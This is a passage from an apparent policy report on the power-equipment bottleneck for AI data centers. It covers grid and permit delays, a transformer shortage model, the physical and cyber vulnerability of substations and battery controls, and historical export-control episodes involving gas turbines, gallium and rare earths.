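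The case for speed is more convincing than the case for solar. The grid waits come from records of power plants seeking connections, because comparable data for data centers are scarce, and waits for the two can differ a lot. The gas plants in the model also take longer than small turbines would, and the model omits piston engines and fuel cells. When Newkirk and colleagues shorten the gas timeline to three years, gas wins in 35% of locations and solar's share falls to 56%.

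Each AI company has good reason to pay for speed, but until new factories open, higher bids mostly determine which companies wait for the limited production slots. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold production of their main equipment three to four years ahead, and buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to reserve a place. A 15% deposit on a $2.5 billion system is $375 million. Holding that deposit for three years at 7% interest costs about $80 million, equal to two days of chip rental, but a small developer may not be able to raise the deposit itself.

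### Permits, neighbors and finance

The data that separate causes of delay cover different kinds of projects and disagree about which cause comes first.

| Source | What it covers | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | US data centers | Supply chains and labor are the most common |
| Sightline Climate | Large data centers worldwide | Power constraints, local opposition, grid equipment |
| PJM | Schedule changes at power plants | Permits 29%, supply chains 23% |
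| AGC survey | Contractors on all kinds of buildings | Labor delayed projects at 42% of firms, electrical equipment at 29% |

None of these isolates how much equipment shortages delay AI campuses. The categories also overlap. For example, a developer may blame a late connection on the grid when the utility is waiting for a breaker.

In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to build the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius in four months. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, late deliveries from suppliers added two months. Installation and testing then took longer than planned, and they estimate that the work finished after 10 or 11 months. Late deliveries therefore explain about a third of the delay. Most of the delay came from an unrealistic schedule, and the project was still very fast by industry standards.

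Financing problems and changing plans can also stop a project. OpenAI and Oracle discussed expanding the Abilene campus from 1.2 gigawatts to 2, then dropped the idea because of financing and OpenAI's shifting forecasts of its needs, according to Sightline Climate's *OpenAI's Texas pullback, $32bn to privatize AES* (2026).

Local opposition has become a much larger obstacle. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cites a count of about 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that opponents and others blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that most of this total consisted of speculative projects that had not ordered any equipment. The statewide ban that Maine's governor vetoed, for example, would have affected less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity.

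That dismissal now looks outdated. Over the summer, the governor of Texas paused nearly 50 gigawatts of requests for grid connections, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*. By late September, local opposition and shortages of labor and equipment were threatening even projects backed by big technology companies, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that after the November midterm elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risks, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

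Much of that capacity would never have opened anyway. At the end of 2025, developers were actively working on only a third of the 241-gigawatt US pipeline, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Newly added US data center capacity slows down considerably in Q4 2025*. Zou and Taylor, the founders of Currence, estimate in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that companies will never build about half of the US capacity they have announced, and SemiAnalysis agrees with them on this point.

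Waits for permits and equipment also run at the same time. If a transformer takes 29 months and a permit takes 36, getting the transformer sooner doesn't shorten the total wait. Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico ran into this problem. Its developers first applied to power it with gas turbines, and chose the models for one of its two power plants "depending on availability for purchase." State regulators found that the plants could emit far more pollution than the application allowed for. In April 2026 the developers switched to fuel cells, which are cleaner and easier to get. But the fuel cells needed the same new gas pipeline, and New Mexico had already refused to let it cross state land. In May, federal regulators opened a full review of the route. In June, Oracle still expected to deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until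 2029.

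## Exposure to disruption and foreign suppliers

A country can be well protected against having its equipment supply delayed or cut off but badly exposed to failures at working data centers, or the reverse. If all foreign factories stopped shipping transformers and breakers to the United States, existing data centers would keep running, but developers would open fewer new ones once they had used up the equipment already delivered. Sabotage, hacking or an ordinary breakdown can shut down a working campus, and an operator without a spare transformer may wait years for a new one.

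### A model of shortages to 2030

*Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, Johns Hopkins, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how losing foreign supply would affect new construction. It covers transformers, uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), and the converters that connect solar farms, wind turbines, batteries and car chargers to the grid. Manufacturers rarely publish their capacity, so the paper's four-step model assumes that materials limit how much equipment the country can get.

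1. Estimate how much equipment growth will require. Each gigawatt of new generating capacity needs 5.67 GVA of transformers, because the power passes through several on its way to the user.

2. Add replacements for equipment that wears out. The share of units retired by age *t* is 1 − exp(−(*t*/α)^β), where α and β depend on the equipment. For transformers in the more optimistic case, α is 49.6 years and β is 4.6, so 31% retire by age 40. Half of all UPS units retire within nine years.

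3. Convert the equipment into materials. One GVA of ordinary transformers contains about 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper.

4. Compare this with the supply of ten materials, and divide up whatever is scarce. The model first builds complete sets of equipment in fixed proportions. Any material left over goes to grid transformers, then to power plant equipment, and last to data centers and car chargers.

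In the moderate scenario, electricity demand grows 1.8% a year, and developers finish every data center under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning, and 10% of those in early planning. In the high scenario, demand grows 2.8% a year, and developers finish all the data centers in advanced planning and 30% of those in early planning. The table shows the shortfalls in 2030.

| Scenario | Transformers | All equipment |
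|---|---|---|
| Moderate growth | None | 16.0% |
| High growth | 14.5% | 28.5% |
| High growth with a trade disruption | 25.0% | 36.2% |
| High growth with better use of transformers | 5.0% | 22.3% |

The trade disruption cuts materials from "geopolitically less predictable" partners, those outside NATO and several other groups of allies, neighbors and neutral states, by 70%. This adds 10.5 percentage points to the transformer shortfall. The effect is not larger partly because, in the model, the United States supplies 79% of the steel and 61% of the copper by 2030, and Canada and Mexico keep shipping materials.

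In the last scenario, sensors track each transformer's condition so operators can safely put more load on it when the weather is cool. Yao and Dvorkin assume this reduces the need for new transformers by 10%. That reduction narrows the gap by 74 GVA, almost as much as the 77 GVA that the trade disruption adds.

Press reports have muddled the last column. Tuddenham gives 30% and 36% as the shortages of equipment *other than* transformers, but both figures include transformers. Without them, the high-growth shortfall is far larger:

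(269.6 − 107.3) ÷ (946.6 − 738.8) ≈ 78%

Here 269.6 GVA is the total shortfall, 946.6 GVA is total demand, and the subtracted figures are for transformers. The 78% figure depends heavily on the fourth step, which meets transformer demand first.

That step also makes the model a poor guide to AI, because it puts data centers last in line for equipment. Even with moderate growth, the model projects that data centers will be 40% short of their own transformers and 63% short of UPS units in 2030. In a real shortage, data centers would be near the front of the line because they would outbid utilities and car-charging companies, which would go without.

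Tuddenham also reports that data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the shortfall. That figure must include the power plants and grid equipment that serve data centers, because equipment at data centers and car chargers makes up only 15% of the shortfall in the high-growth scenario.

### Reasons to doubt the numbers

The model shows no shortage in 2025 or 2026, but Wood Mackenzie estimated a 30% shortfall of power transformers in 2025, and buyers were waiting two years or more. The model misses this because it doesn't account for limits on factory space, test bays or skilled workers, so real shortages could be worse than it suggests. Dvorkin seems to agree. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes him as expecting transformer shortages by 2030 even without the most aggressive growth in demand, although the model's moderate scenario shows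 none.

Other simplifications make the shortage look too large. Yao and Dvorkin trace the materials that go into American-made equipment and do not seem to count finished imports separately, though imports supply about 80% of the largest transformers. They also leave out prices. Copper is the first material to run out in their model, in 2027, but the 107 GVA of missing transformers would need only about 7,100 tons of it, and the United States uses roughly 1.7 million tons a year. Even at $13,000 a ton, that copper would cost $92 million, while the transformers would sell for more than $3 billion, so their makers could easily outbid buyers such as plumbing suppliers. Grain-oriented steel would be much harder to get by outbidding others, but the model treats all steel as one material.

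The estimate of available materials is also rough. Yao and Dvorkin assume that grid equipment gets 4.6% of the materials used by the whole electrical machinery industry, but the true share ranged from 4.15% to 4.99% between 2012 and 2021. Using the lowest share raises the high-growth shortfall from 28.5% to 36.7%, about as much as the trade disruption does, and using the highest cuts it to 21.4%. The copper figures also seem inconsistent, though they may measure different things. The transformers built in the model in 2030 would contain about 42,000 tons at the model's own rate of copper use, while the paper puts copper use in this manufacturing at 9,200 tons that year.

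The comparison between scenarios is more useful than the percentages themselves, which, as the researchers say, are not forecasts. It suggests that a trade disruption would make an existing shortage considerably worse, but that fast growth in demand would cause a shortage even if every supplier kept shipping.

A long disruption would eventually affect data centers already in operation as well. By the model's lifetime figures, about one in seven UPS units needs replacing within five years, but almost no new transformers do. Campuses with their own gas turbines would also need new blades every few years.

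### Gunfire at Metcalf

An attack can suddenly disable transformers already in service. On April 16, 2013, attackers cut fiber-optic cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, and then fired more than 100 rifle rounds at it. The bullets pierced the cooling systems of 17 transformers, which leaked oil, overheated and shut down. Grid operators rerouted power and avoided a large blackout, but repairs took 27 days and cost more than $15 million.

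The attackers could have done much more damage. The utility was able to repair the transformers on site, but a transformer with ruined windings may need to be replaced. At the average wait of 128 weeks, replacement would have taken about 33 times as long as the repairs did.

San Jose also had other substations to draw on. When someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, in December 2022, about 45,000 customers lost power, some for days. An AI campus with a single substation is more like Moore County. If an attack stopped a 1-gigawatt campus for 27 days, its idle computers would lose about $300 million of value, based on the earlier estimate of $11 million a day. A solid wall around the transformers would cost a tiny fraction of that.

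After the 2013 attack on the Metcalf substation in California, federal regulators required owners of the most important transmission substations to assess the threat of physical attack and protect against it. The rule is meant to prevent widespread blackouts, so it may not cover a data center's own substation. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) still lists isolated, unprotected locations among the weaknesses of large transformers.

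*The U.S. Needs a Resilience Strategy for Its Transformer Shortage* (Davis and Cavanaugh, 2023) warns of a coordinated attack on many sites. This would be much worse than several separate attacks, because the victims would all need spare transformers at the same time. A single attack would harm a large AI company less than a town, because the company can resume a training run from a saved copy at another campus if it has enough chips there.

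### Remote access and the 2020 ban

Much grid equipment now contains small computers, and manufacturers often keep a connection to them after the sale to update software and diagnose faults. Anyone who controls that connection could also change a battery's charging limits or switch the battery off. If an attacker disabled a data center's uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a brief dip in grid power could shut down every server the UPS protects.

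Chinese equipment raises particular concern because Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. *Securing the Modern Grid*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Culler, Stolworthy et al., 2025), describes another law that took effect in 2021. That law requires manufacturers to tell the Chinese government about a security flaw within two days of learning of it, and restricts what anyone may tell people abroad. Beijing can therefore learn about a weakness before foreign users can fix it. But the report describes the worst scenarios as "largely theoretical," since researchers have mostly demonstrated them in laboratories.

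The US government once tried to deal with the problem by banning equipment. In 2019, a large transformer from the Chinese manufacturer JSHP was on its way to WAPA, a federal transmission agency, when the government diverted it to a national laboratory for inspection. The government has never published its findings. *Gridlocked* (Harding and Ottinger) mentions rumors of hidden backdoors in foreign transformers, but rumors are weak evidence after so many years.

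On May 1, 2020, President Trump declared a national emergency over the high-voltage grid in Executive Order 13920, which prohibited purchases of equipment linked to a foreign adversary if officials found that the purchases posed an undue risk. That December, the Energy Department used the order to bar utilities that supply critical military sites from buying certain Chinese equipment, including large transformers. President Biden suspended the order on his first day in office, in January 2021. The department revoked the December ban in April, and the emergency lapsed in May.

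The ban would not have stopped the best-known Chinese hacking campaign against American infrastructure. *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* (Krejsa, 2025), a congressional testimony, describes Volt Typhoon, a state-backed group apparently active in US systems since 2021. The group obtains real users' passwords and blends in with normal traffic, so it does not need Chinese hardware. Krejsa adds that federal cybersecurity rules cover only 10% to 20% of the electricity system. Most equipment on a data center's own side of the meter falls outside those rules.

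### Smart controls and "electrolyte goo"

Benich and colleagues' *Electrotech Moneyball* distinguishes a supply cutoff from an attack on equipment in use. If China stopped selling solar panels, every installed panel would keep working, and the harm would build up over weeks and months. Someone who took over the software that coordinates thousands of batteries could disrupt the grid immediately. The paper concludes that the most urgent risk is in digital controls and that passive hardware matters less.

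One proposed framework has three tests for each technology: how urgently the country needs it and how soon the country will be locked into one supplier; how much damage would spread if someone compromised it; and how much other industries would gain from making it at home. The results sort components into three tiers.

| Tier | Where to buy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At home, under tight control | Battery management software |
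| 2 | From trusted allies | Solar panels, at most |
| 3 | Anywhere, with precautions | Battery cells |

Parts of the same product can belong in different tiers. A grid battery as a whole belongs in the first tier, but its cells, which the paper calls "electrolyte goo," belong in the third. Trusted controls between the cells and the grid can detect odd behavior and disconnect the battery before the problem spreads.

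An attack in Poland in December 2025 supports the focus on controls. Russian state-directed hackers attacked more than 30 energy sites, concentrating on controllers and remote connections. The attack caused no blackout, so it is better evidence of what attackers target than of how much damage they can do.

Inspectors have found undocumented cellular radios in Chinese-made port cranes, batteries and inverters. Benich and colleagues consider poor record-keeping a more likely explanation than deliberate spying, though an undocumented radio is a security risk either way.

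The framework has some weaknesses when applied to an AI campus. It ranks risks mainly by how quickly harm begins and how far it spreads, and gives less attention to how long repairs take. Suppose hackers shut down a whole 1-gigawatt campus for a week. The loss is 7 gigawatt-days of computing power. If the same campus loses one of its four substation transformers and has no spare, it has to shut down about 145 megawatts until a new one arrives:

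0.145 GW × 896 days ≈ 130 gigawatt-days

The "dumb" failure costs almost 19 times as much. But hackers could also damage hardware, for example by making a battery overheat, and repairs would then take much longer than a week.

The boundary between smart and dumb equipment is also shifting. Culler and colleagues note that large transformers increasingly contain processors and networked sensors. Benich and colleagues could answer that this is why they divide products into parts. A buyer could accept a transformer's foreign steel and copper but insist on a trusted controller for its tap changer. That seems sensible, but their paper applies the framework only to batteries and solar panels, so it doesn't show how a transformer would rank.

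Buying controls from domestic suppliers would not make them safe either. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in a routine update from SolarWinds, an American software company, and reached thousands of organizations that trusted the company. The paper uses this case to show the danger of remote updates. The case also shows that software needs checking even when the supplier is American.

Buying battery cells from any country keeps costs down but leaves the United States dependent on China for them. Benich and colleagues accept this dependence for now but call it intolerable in the long run. Their ranking of equipment is a good guide to what needs security checks first, but a much weaker guide to what a country should stockpile.

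### The Strait of Hormuz

Supply can also stop when nobody targets the buyer. In 2026, war effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* focuses mostly on the consequences for AI chips, because chipmaking needs helium from Qatar. The effect on power equipment was less direct.

S&P Global's *Middle East war hits renewable energy supply chains directly and indirectly* (2026) reports disruptions to aluminum and copper, and shortages of petrochemicals that threatened battery production. Qatar stopped making aluminum. Copper was affected because some copper and nickel producers process ore with acid made from sulfur. About half of the sulfur shipped by sea passes through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Strait of Hormuz Blockade Snarls Supply Chains for Manufacturers*.

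AI campuses use too little of these metals for this to matter much. By Yao and Dvorkin's figures, the building-level transformers for thirty 1-gigawatt campuses would contain about 4,900 tons of aluminum, and the world produces more than 70 million tons a year. A 400-ton transformer also holds about 76 tons of oil. A $100-a-barrel rise in the price of oil would add roughly $54,000 to the cost of such a unit, which is $10 million or more.

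Batteries were also fairly safe from the war in the Gulf. An analyst quoted in Energy-Storage.news' *Strait of Hormuz closure creates complexity for global energy storage markets* saw no direct effect on energy storage, because China, not the Middle East, dominates the supply chain, though shipping and manufacturing costs could rise. China's dominance does, however, leave buyers vulnerable to Beijing.

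The closure was therefore a mild test for this equipment. A fire at a plant that makes tap changers or bushings could do more harm, because transformer makers have few other suppliers for these parts.

### Stockpiles, standard designs and allied suppliers

Each way of preparing for a disruption works against some dangers and not others.

| Measure | Rival stops exports | Transformer destroyed | Controls hacked |
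|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of materials | Keeps friendly factories running for a time | Little help | No help |
| Spare transformers | Replace failed units but add little new capacity | Strong protection, if the spare fits | Help only if the attack damages a transformer |
| Standard designs | Make it easier to switch factories | Let many sites share spares | May expose many sites to the same flaw |
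| Allied suppliers | Strong protection, if they have room | Little help | Remove one way in |

Stockpiling materials for transformers would be cheap. At the Johns Hopkins rates, the substation transformers for thirty 1-gigawatt campuses would contain about 46,000 tons of steel and 3,000 tons of copper, which would cost less than $200 million even at $3,000 a ton for steel and $13,000 a ton for copper. But the core steel has to be the right grade, and a stockpile cannot shorten the wait when transformer factories are already at capacity.

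Finished spares are harder to stockpile. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America’s Grid* points out that the largest transformers cost millions of dollars and are designed for particular locations. According to Pereira, manufacturers build only about 1.3 large transformers per design, so a typical spare fits very few substations. Smaller distribution transformers come in more than 80,000 configurations.

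American utilities have several ways to share spare transformers. Members of the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, which began in 2006, must sell a spare to another member after a terrorist attack, but only if the president declares an emergency. SpareConnect helps utilities find each other's spares without obliging them to sell. Grid Assurance, a private company, stores transformers in warehouses for subscribing utilities. GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023) concludes that the Energy Department could do more to support such efforts, for example by encouraging smaller utilities to take part.

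Standard designs make every spare more useful. Suppose an AI company has ten campuses with four large transformers each, 1% of the transformers fail each year, and a replacement takes two and a half years. On average, one failed unit is awaiting replacement at any time:

40 × 0.01 × 2.5 = 1

If the transformers are interchangeable and fail independently, three shared spares would protect the company better than ten separate ones. The shared spares would be too few about 2% of the time. If each of the ten campuses has a different design and keeps its own spare, at least one campus would be short about 5% of the time. The advantage of sharing disappears if the transformers fail together, as they might in a coordinated attack or because of a flaw in the common design.

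Smaller transformers also travel faster. In a 2012 government test, crews moved three single-phase transformers, which together did the work of one very large three-phase unit, from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in less than a week. A company with campuses in several states could keep a spare set in the middle of the country, though the set would probably cost more than a single three-phase unit.

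Buying from allies protects mainly against a rival's decision to stop exports, and even that protection is incomplete, because a transformer from Mexico may contain Chinese steel. NIAC considers domestic production the safest choice, Canada and Mexico slightly riskier, and distant allies riskier still, since their transformers have to cross the ocean on merchant ships. A war over Taiwan could disrupt shipments from South Korea and Japan even if both governments wanted to help, but transformers from Mexico could still arrive by rail.

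## Withholding equipment as an export control

Governments withhold equipment from other countries for two reasons. The first is denial, which means limiting how much another country has of something, such as AI computing power, by refusing to sell what it needs to build more. Denial can succeed even if the other country never changes its policies. The second is leverage, which means threatening to stop sales unless the other country makes a concession. US controls on AI chips mostly aim at denial, while China has mostly used its rare earths, metals used in magnets, coatings and electronics, for leverage. Governments have also withheld gas turbines several times since 1982, with less success.

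### Five premises

The best-known theory of this kind of power comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*. They observe that much of the world's money, data and goods passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do this, the state needs laws and agencies that let it give the order, and the agreement of any allies that share authority over the hub. The United States and its allies could exclude a country from the messaging system that banks use for international payments. American companies were just as central to the internet, but no American institution could make them cut a country off.

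For power equipment and AI, the argument has five premises.

1. The sender controls the supply.
2. The target cannot replace the equipment in time. For AI this means within two or three years, about as long as a large data center takes to build.
3. The sender can deny the equipment to AI without denying it to hospitals and homes.
4. Allies that make the same equipment join in.
5. The sender can bear the cost, including lost sales and retaliation.

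If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, all five would hold only a third of the time:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The premises are not really independent, because a government whose allies join in also controls more of the supply. The third premise is essential for denial but matters less for leverage, because a government that wants a concession may gain from hurting many industries at once. Leverage also requires that the target would rather make the concession than go without the equipment.

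Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, accepts the theory but thinks officials apply it too widely. The Cato Institute complains that everyone in Washington embraced it soon after it appeared. Drezner stresses that the strongest hubs become more useful as more people join them. A bank that leaves the payment network loses contact with every other bank, whereas a transformer works equally well whoever else owns the same brand. Drezner also finds few successes in energy, where buyers tend to be wary from the start because governments are so visibly involved, but expects control to last longer in industries that need huge fixed investments. Steel mills and blade foundries need such investments.

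### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. About 120 gas turbines would drive the compressors that pushed the gas along. Companies in West Germany, Italy and Britain were building the turbines around rotors from General Electric. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped General Electric from shipping more rotors. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American licenses.

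The European governments wanted the gas and the factory jobs, and denied that Washington had authority over contracts signed in Europe. France ordered the French subsidiary of an American company, Dresser, to deliver its compressors. Britain ordered the turbine maker John Brown to honor its contract. General Electric had already shipped about 20 rotors, and a French company had a license to make more. When companies delivered, Washington punished them by restricting their access to American goods, but it lifted the embargo in November 1982 in return for a promise of joint studies on trade with the Soviet bloc.

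The Soviet Union made no concession over Poland that anyone could trace to the missing turbines. It began delivering gas to France at the start of 1984, roughly on schedule, partly because its older pipelines had spare capacity. The embargo probably did raise Soviet costs, since Soviet factories had to rush their own less reliable turbines into service. But the United States had claimed control of a supply chain it shared with its allies, and the embargo failed when they refused to join.

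### Turbines in Crimea and Russia

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the European Union banned sales of power equipment for use there. In 2015 a Siemens joint venture sold four large gas turbines to a Russian state-owned company, which said they were for a plant on the Russian mainland. In 2017 the turbines turned up in Crimea. Siemens sued in a Russian court to recover them and lost. It then stopped supplying power equipment to state-controlled Russian customers, and the EU added several Russian officials and companies to its sanctions list. By March 2019 the turbines were running in two Crimean power plants with a combined capacity of 940 megawatts, about a year behind schedule.

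Turbines this large are hard to hide, and journalists soon found them, but the seller did not get them back. A seller has the most power before delivery, and afterwards has to rely on the customer's need for spare parts and service.

Western governments cooperated far better after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. General Electric, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi stopped selling new turbines to Russia, and the EU banned turbine exports to the country. Russia delayed some new power plants and turned to other suppliers. When the American company Baker Hughes stopped deliveries to a gas export plant in the Arctic, the plant's owner bought Chinese turbines and started the first production line at the end of 2023. In 2022 Iran announced a contract to supply Russia with 40 turbines, but it is unclear how many Iran delivered. Russian manufacturers revived their own large turbines, including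 a 110-megawatt model that had been in development for decades.

Russia kept its electricity supply running because it already had plenty of older plants. The cutoff delayed new plants and made them less efficient, but it did not end the war. The same delay would hurt an AI developer in a hurry more than an electricity system that is hardly growing.

The invasion also showed that countries may stop withholding equipment when doing so hurts them too much. In June 2022 Russia's state gas company Gazprom cut deliveries through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to Germany by 60%. It blamed Canadian sanctions, which had stranded one of the pipeline's turbines at a repair shop in Montreal. Germany needed the gas, so it asked Canada to waive the sanctions for the turbine, and Canada did so despite Ukrainian objections. Gazprom then refused to accept the turbine and cut deliveries further.

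### Gallium and rare earths

China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls. Gallium prices outside China rose sharply, but Washington kept the controls. American buyers had some stocks, and traders routed at least some of the banned antimony through other countries. The Pentagon invested modestly in replacement gallium. According to Golden, it provided about $30 million to recover the metal from waste in Louisiana.

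The rare earth controls had a much larger effect. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths. Some car factories ran short of magnets within weeks. That June, China agreed to speed up licenses, and the United States agreed to lift new restrictions on several products, including chip-design software. In September, the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by a company already on it. In October, China added five more rare earths to its controls. The new rules also covered foreign-made products that contain Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign-made chips (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

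In November 2025 the two governments agreed to suspend their newest measures for a year. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, Senate committee testimony in favor of stricter chip controls, says that the administration shelved the blacklist rule after Beijing threatened retaliation. This is the clearest success for leverage among these cases, and the concession was on export controls themselves. Washington had also made threats, including much higher tariffs, so both sides gave something up. *Foreign Affairs* describes a reversal in which China and others use chokepoints against the country that had relied most on this tactic.

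China pays very little to withhold some of these materials. Wang (2026), in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, a report for the Chinese news site Guancha, gives figures for yttrium oxide, which protects turbine blades and parts of chipmaking machines. Chinese exports to Japan fell from 887 tons in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tons in the same months of 2026. At the Chinese price of $9,144 a ton, the missing exports were worth:

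(887 − 18) × $9,144 ≈ $7.9 million

For comparison, one large American company was reportedly losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it could not get Chinese export licenses for rare earths.

Japan resisted the pressure. EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026) reports that Japanese officials sought American help to persuade Beijing to ease the controls. Japan also bought from South Korea and the United States, but its total imports of yttrium oxide still fell by about 70%, to 294 tons.

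Yttrium can become very expensive without halting gas turbine production. On November 17, 2026, the oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and $9 in China, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). If coating a large gas turbine takes 10 kilograms, as estimated earlier, the material costs $16,500 even at the American price, a trivial amount for a machine worth tens of millions of dollars. Even the 18 tons that reached Japan would coat 1,800 turbines, although jet engines and chipmaking machines need the material too. Two North American coating companies had to pause some production in February 2026, and one of them kept its remaining stock for large customers such as engine makers. Turbine makers would probably be among the last to run out.

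### Replacing Chinese rare earths

China had held back rare earths once before, during a dispute with Japan in 2010. It now seems too optimistic to conclude, as Drezner did ten years later, that this weakened China's power in the long run because buyers looked for other suppliers. In 2011 the Japanese trading house Sojitz began working with Lynas, an Australian company that mines rare earths and separates them in Malaysia. Sojitz first imported the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium from Malaysia only in October 2025. Lynas plans to produce yttrium there by 2028. The consulting firm CRU estimates that China still has about 99% of the world's capacity for separating heavy rare earths.

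The ore is less scarce than the plants that separate one rare earth from another. Investors hesitate to build these plants because China could lower prices by exporting more. A government can reduce this risk by guaranteeing a minimum price. The Pentagon, for example, guarantees the American producer MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for two magnet metals over ten years. Paul Wong and Jacob White of the investment firm Sprott argue that the yttrium price gap will probably narrow, but that even a smaller premium could make Western projects viable.

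New sources of yttrium are starting to appear. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado in November 2026, and France's Solvay expects to receive raw material from Brazil in 2028. China's hold on the supply should weaken in the next few years, as long as buyers keep supporting the new plants after the shortage eases.

### The truce after a year

The one-year suspension ran out in November 2026, and China extended it by only two months. The table shows the position at the start of December.

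| Chinese control | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Ban on exports of dual-use goods to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licenses for seven rare earths, including yttrium | April 2025 | In force |
| Licenses for five more rare earths, some battery materials and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

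AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the first extension, on November 9, came as the two governments negotiated a longer-lasting trade deal. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the second, on November 24, covered gallium and related materials. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher who calls it a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility." The two-month term also lets Beijing threaten again in January to restore the controls.

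The truce never covered the yttrium licenses. China exported about 60 tons of yttrium oxide to the United States in March 2026 and none in May or June. Exports resumed in July, and *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* (Smith, 2026) calls this a possible reprieve for American aerospace companies. Wang adds that some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship even with a license because they fear the goods could end up with a banned user.

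### China as the target

Withholding transformers, breakers or batteries from China would achieve very little, because China makes its own. Large gas turbines are a partial exception, since Chinese manufacturers have long depended on Western and Japanese designs. But gas provides only about 3% of China's electricity, while coal provides more than half.

China also has much more power than its AI chips can use. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. At 131 megawatts per 100,000 chips, the rate used by Newkirk and colleagues, all of China's AI chips would need about:

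3 × 660,000 × 131 MW ÷ 100,000 ≈ 2,600 MW

China added more than 400,000 megawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Much of that was solar and wind, which don't run all the time, and Chinese chips use more power than the H100 for the same work. The real power requirement could be several times higher and still be a small part of the capacity China adds each year.

China could also retaliate against an allied turbine embargo, and it has more to withhold than the allies do. It could restore the gallium ban or refuse more export licenses for the yttrium that Western turbine makers need.

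### The Gulf states as the target

The argument is more plausible for countries that import both chips and turbines. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia plan very large AI data centers and have long bought gas turbines from companies in the United States, Germany and Japan. If those three countries agreed to withhold turbines, the Gulf states would have trouble finding turbines of the same size and quality elsewhere.

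Manufacturers would lose little by refusing one customer now, because their factories are sold out for years and another buyer would take the production slot. In 1982, by contrast, European turbine makers badly needed the Soviet orders.

However, the Gulf states have other ways to get power. The Emirati company Masdar is building 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which together should supply a gigawatt around the clock from 2027. It chose Chinese suppliers for both. A campus could use a similar plant, which might well be ready before a new large turbine arrived. South Korea's Doosan could also sell turbines, unless Seoul joined the embargo.

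The bigger difficulty is that power equipment is hard to withhold from AI alone. Suppose a country has 40 gigawatts of generating capacity and its AI campus needs 1 gigawatt. If exporters refuse a turbine for the campus but sell one for a city, the government can install the new turbine in the city and send existing power to the campus. Blocking this would mean refusing all turbines, including those for the air conditioning and desalination that Gulf cities need to be habitable in summer. Even then, the campus would need only 2.5% of the country's existing capacity.

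Washington also has a better tool against these countries, which want American chips. It can refuse to sell them the chips or attach conditions to the sale. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes how the administration allowed chip sales to Middle Eastern countries while demanding "rigorous security and reporting requirements." A turbine embargo would add pressure mainly if a Gulf state already had the chips and broke the conditions, or if it bought Chinese chips instead.

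### China as the sender

Several of the premises hold for China acting against the United States. It dominates the supply of batteries, gallium and yttrium, so it does not need allies to join. It also has no need to spare hospitals or car factories if it wants a concession, because their complaints add to the pressure on Washington.

The cost to China of withholding exports varies greatly between products. A full cutoff of batteries would hurt Chinese companies badly, while withholding yttrium would cost China very little. Beijing therefore has reason to withhold materials with small markets and wide effects, which are not the ones that would slow AI construction most directly.

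China's leverage could still help its AI companies indirectly. Beijing can threaten carmakers and aircraft companies until Washington weakens its chip controls, instead of trying to stop American AI campuses. The shelved blacklist rule suggests this can work, at least for limited concessions. Beijing has also pressed for larger ones, but the United States has kept its most advanced chips off limits.

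### Chips on the same premises

Advanced chips and the tools for making them meet the premises much better than power equipment does.

| Premise | AI chips and chipmaking tools | Power equipment |
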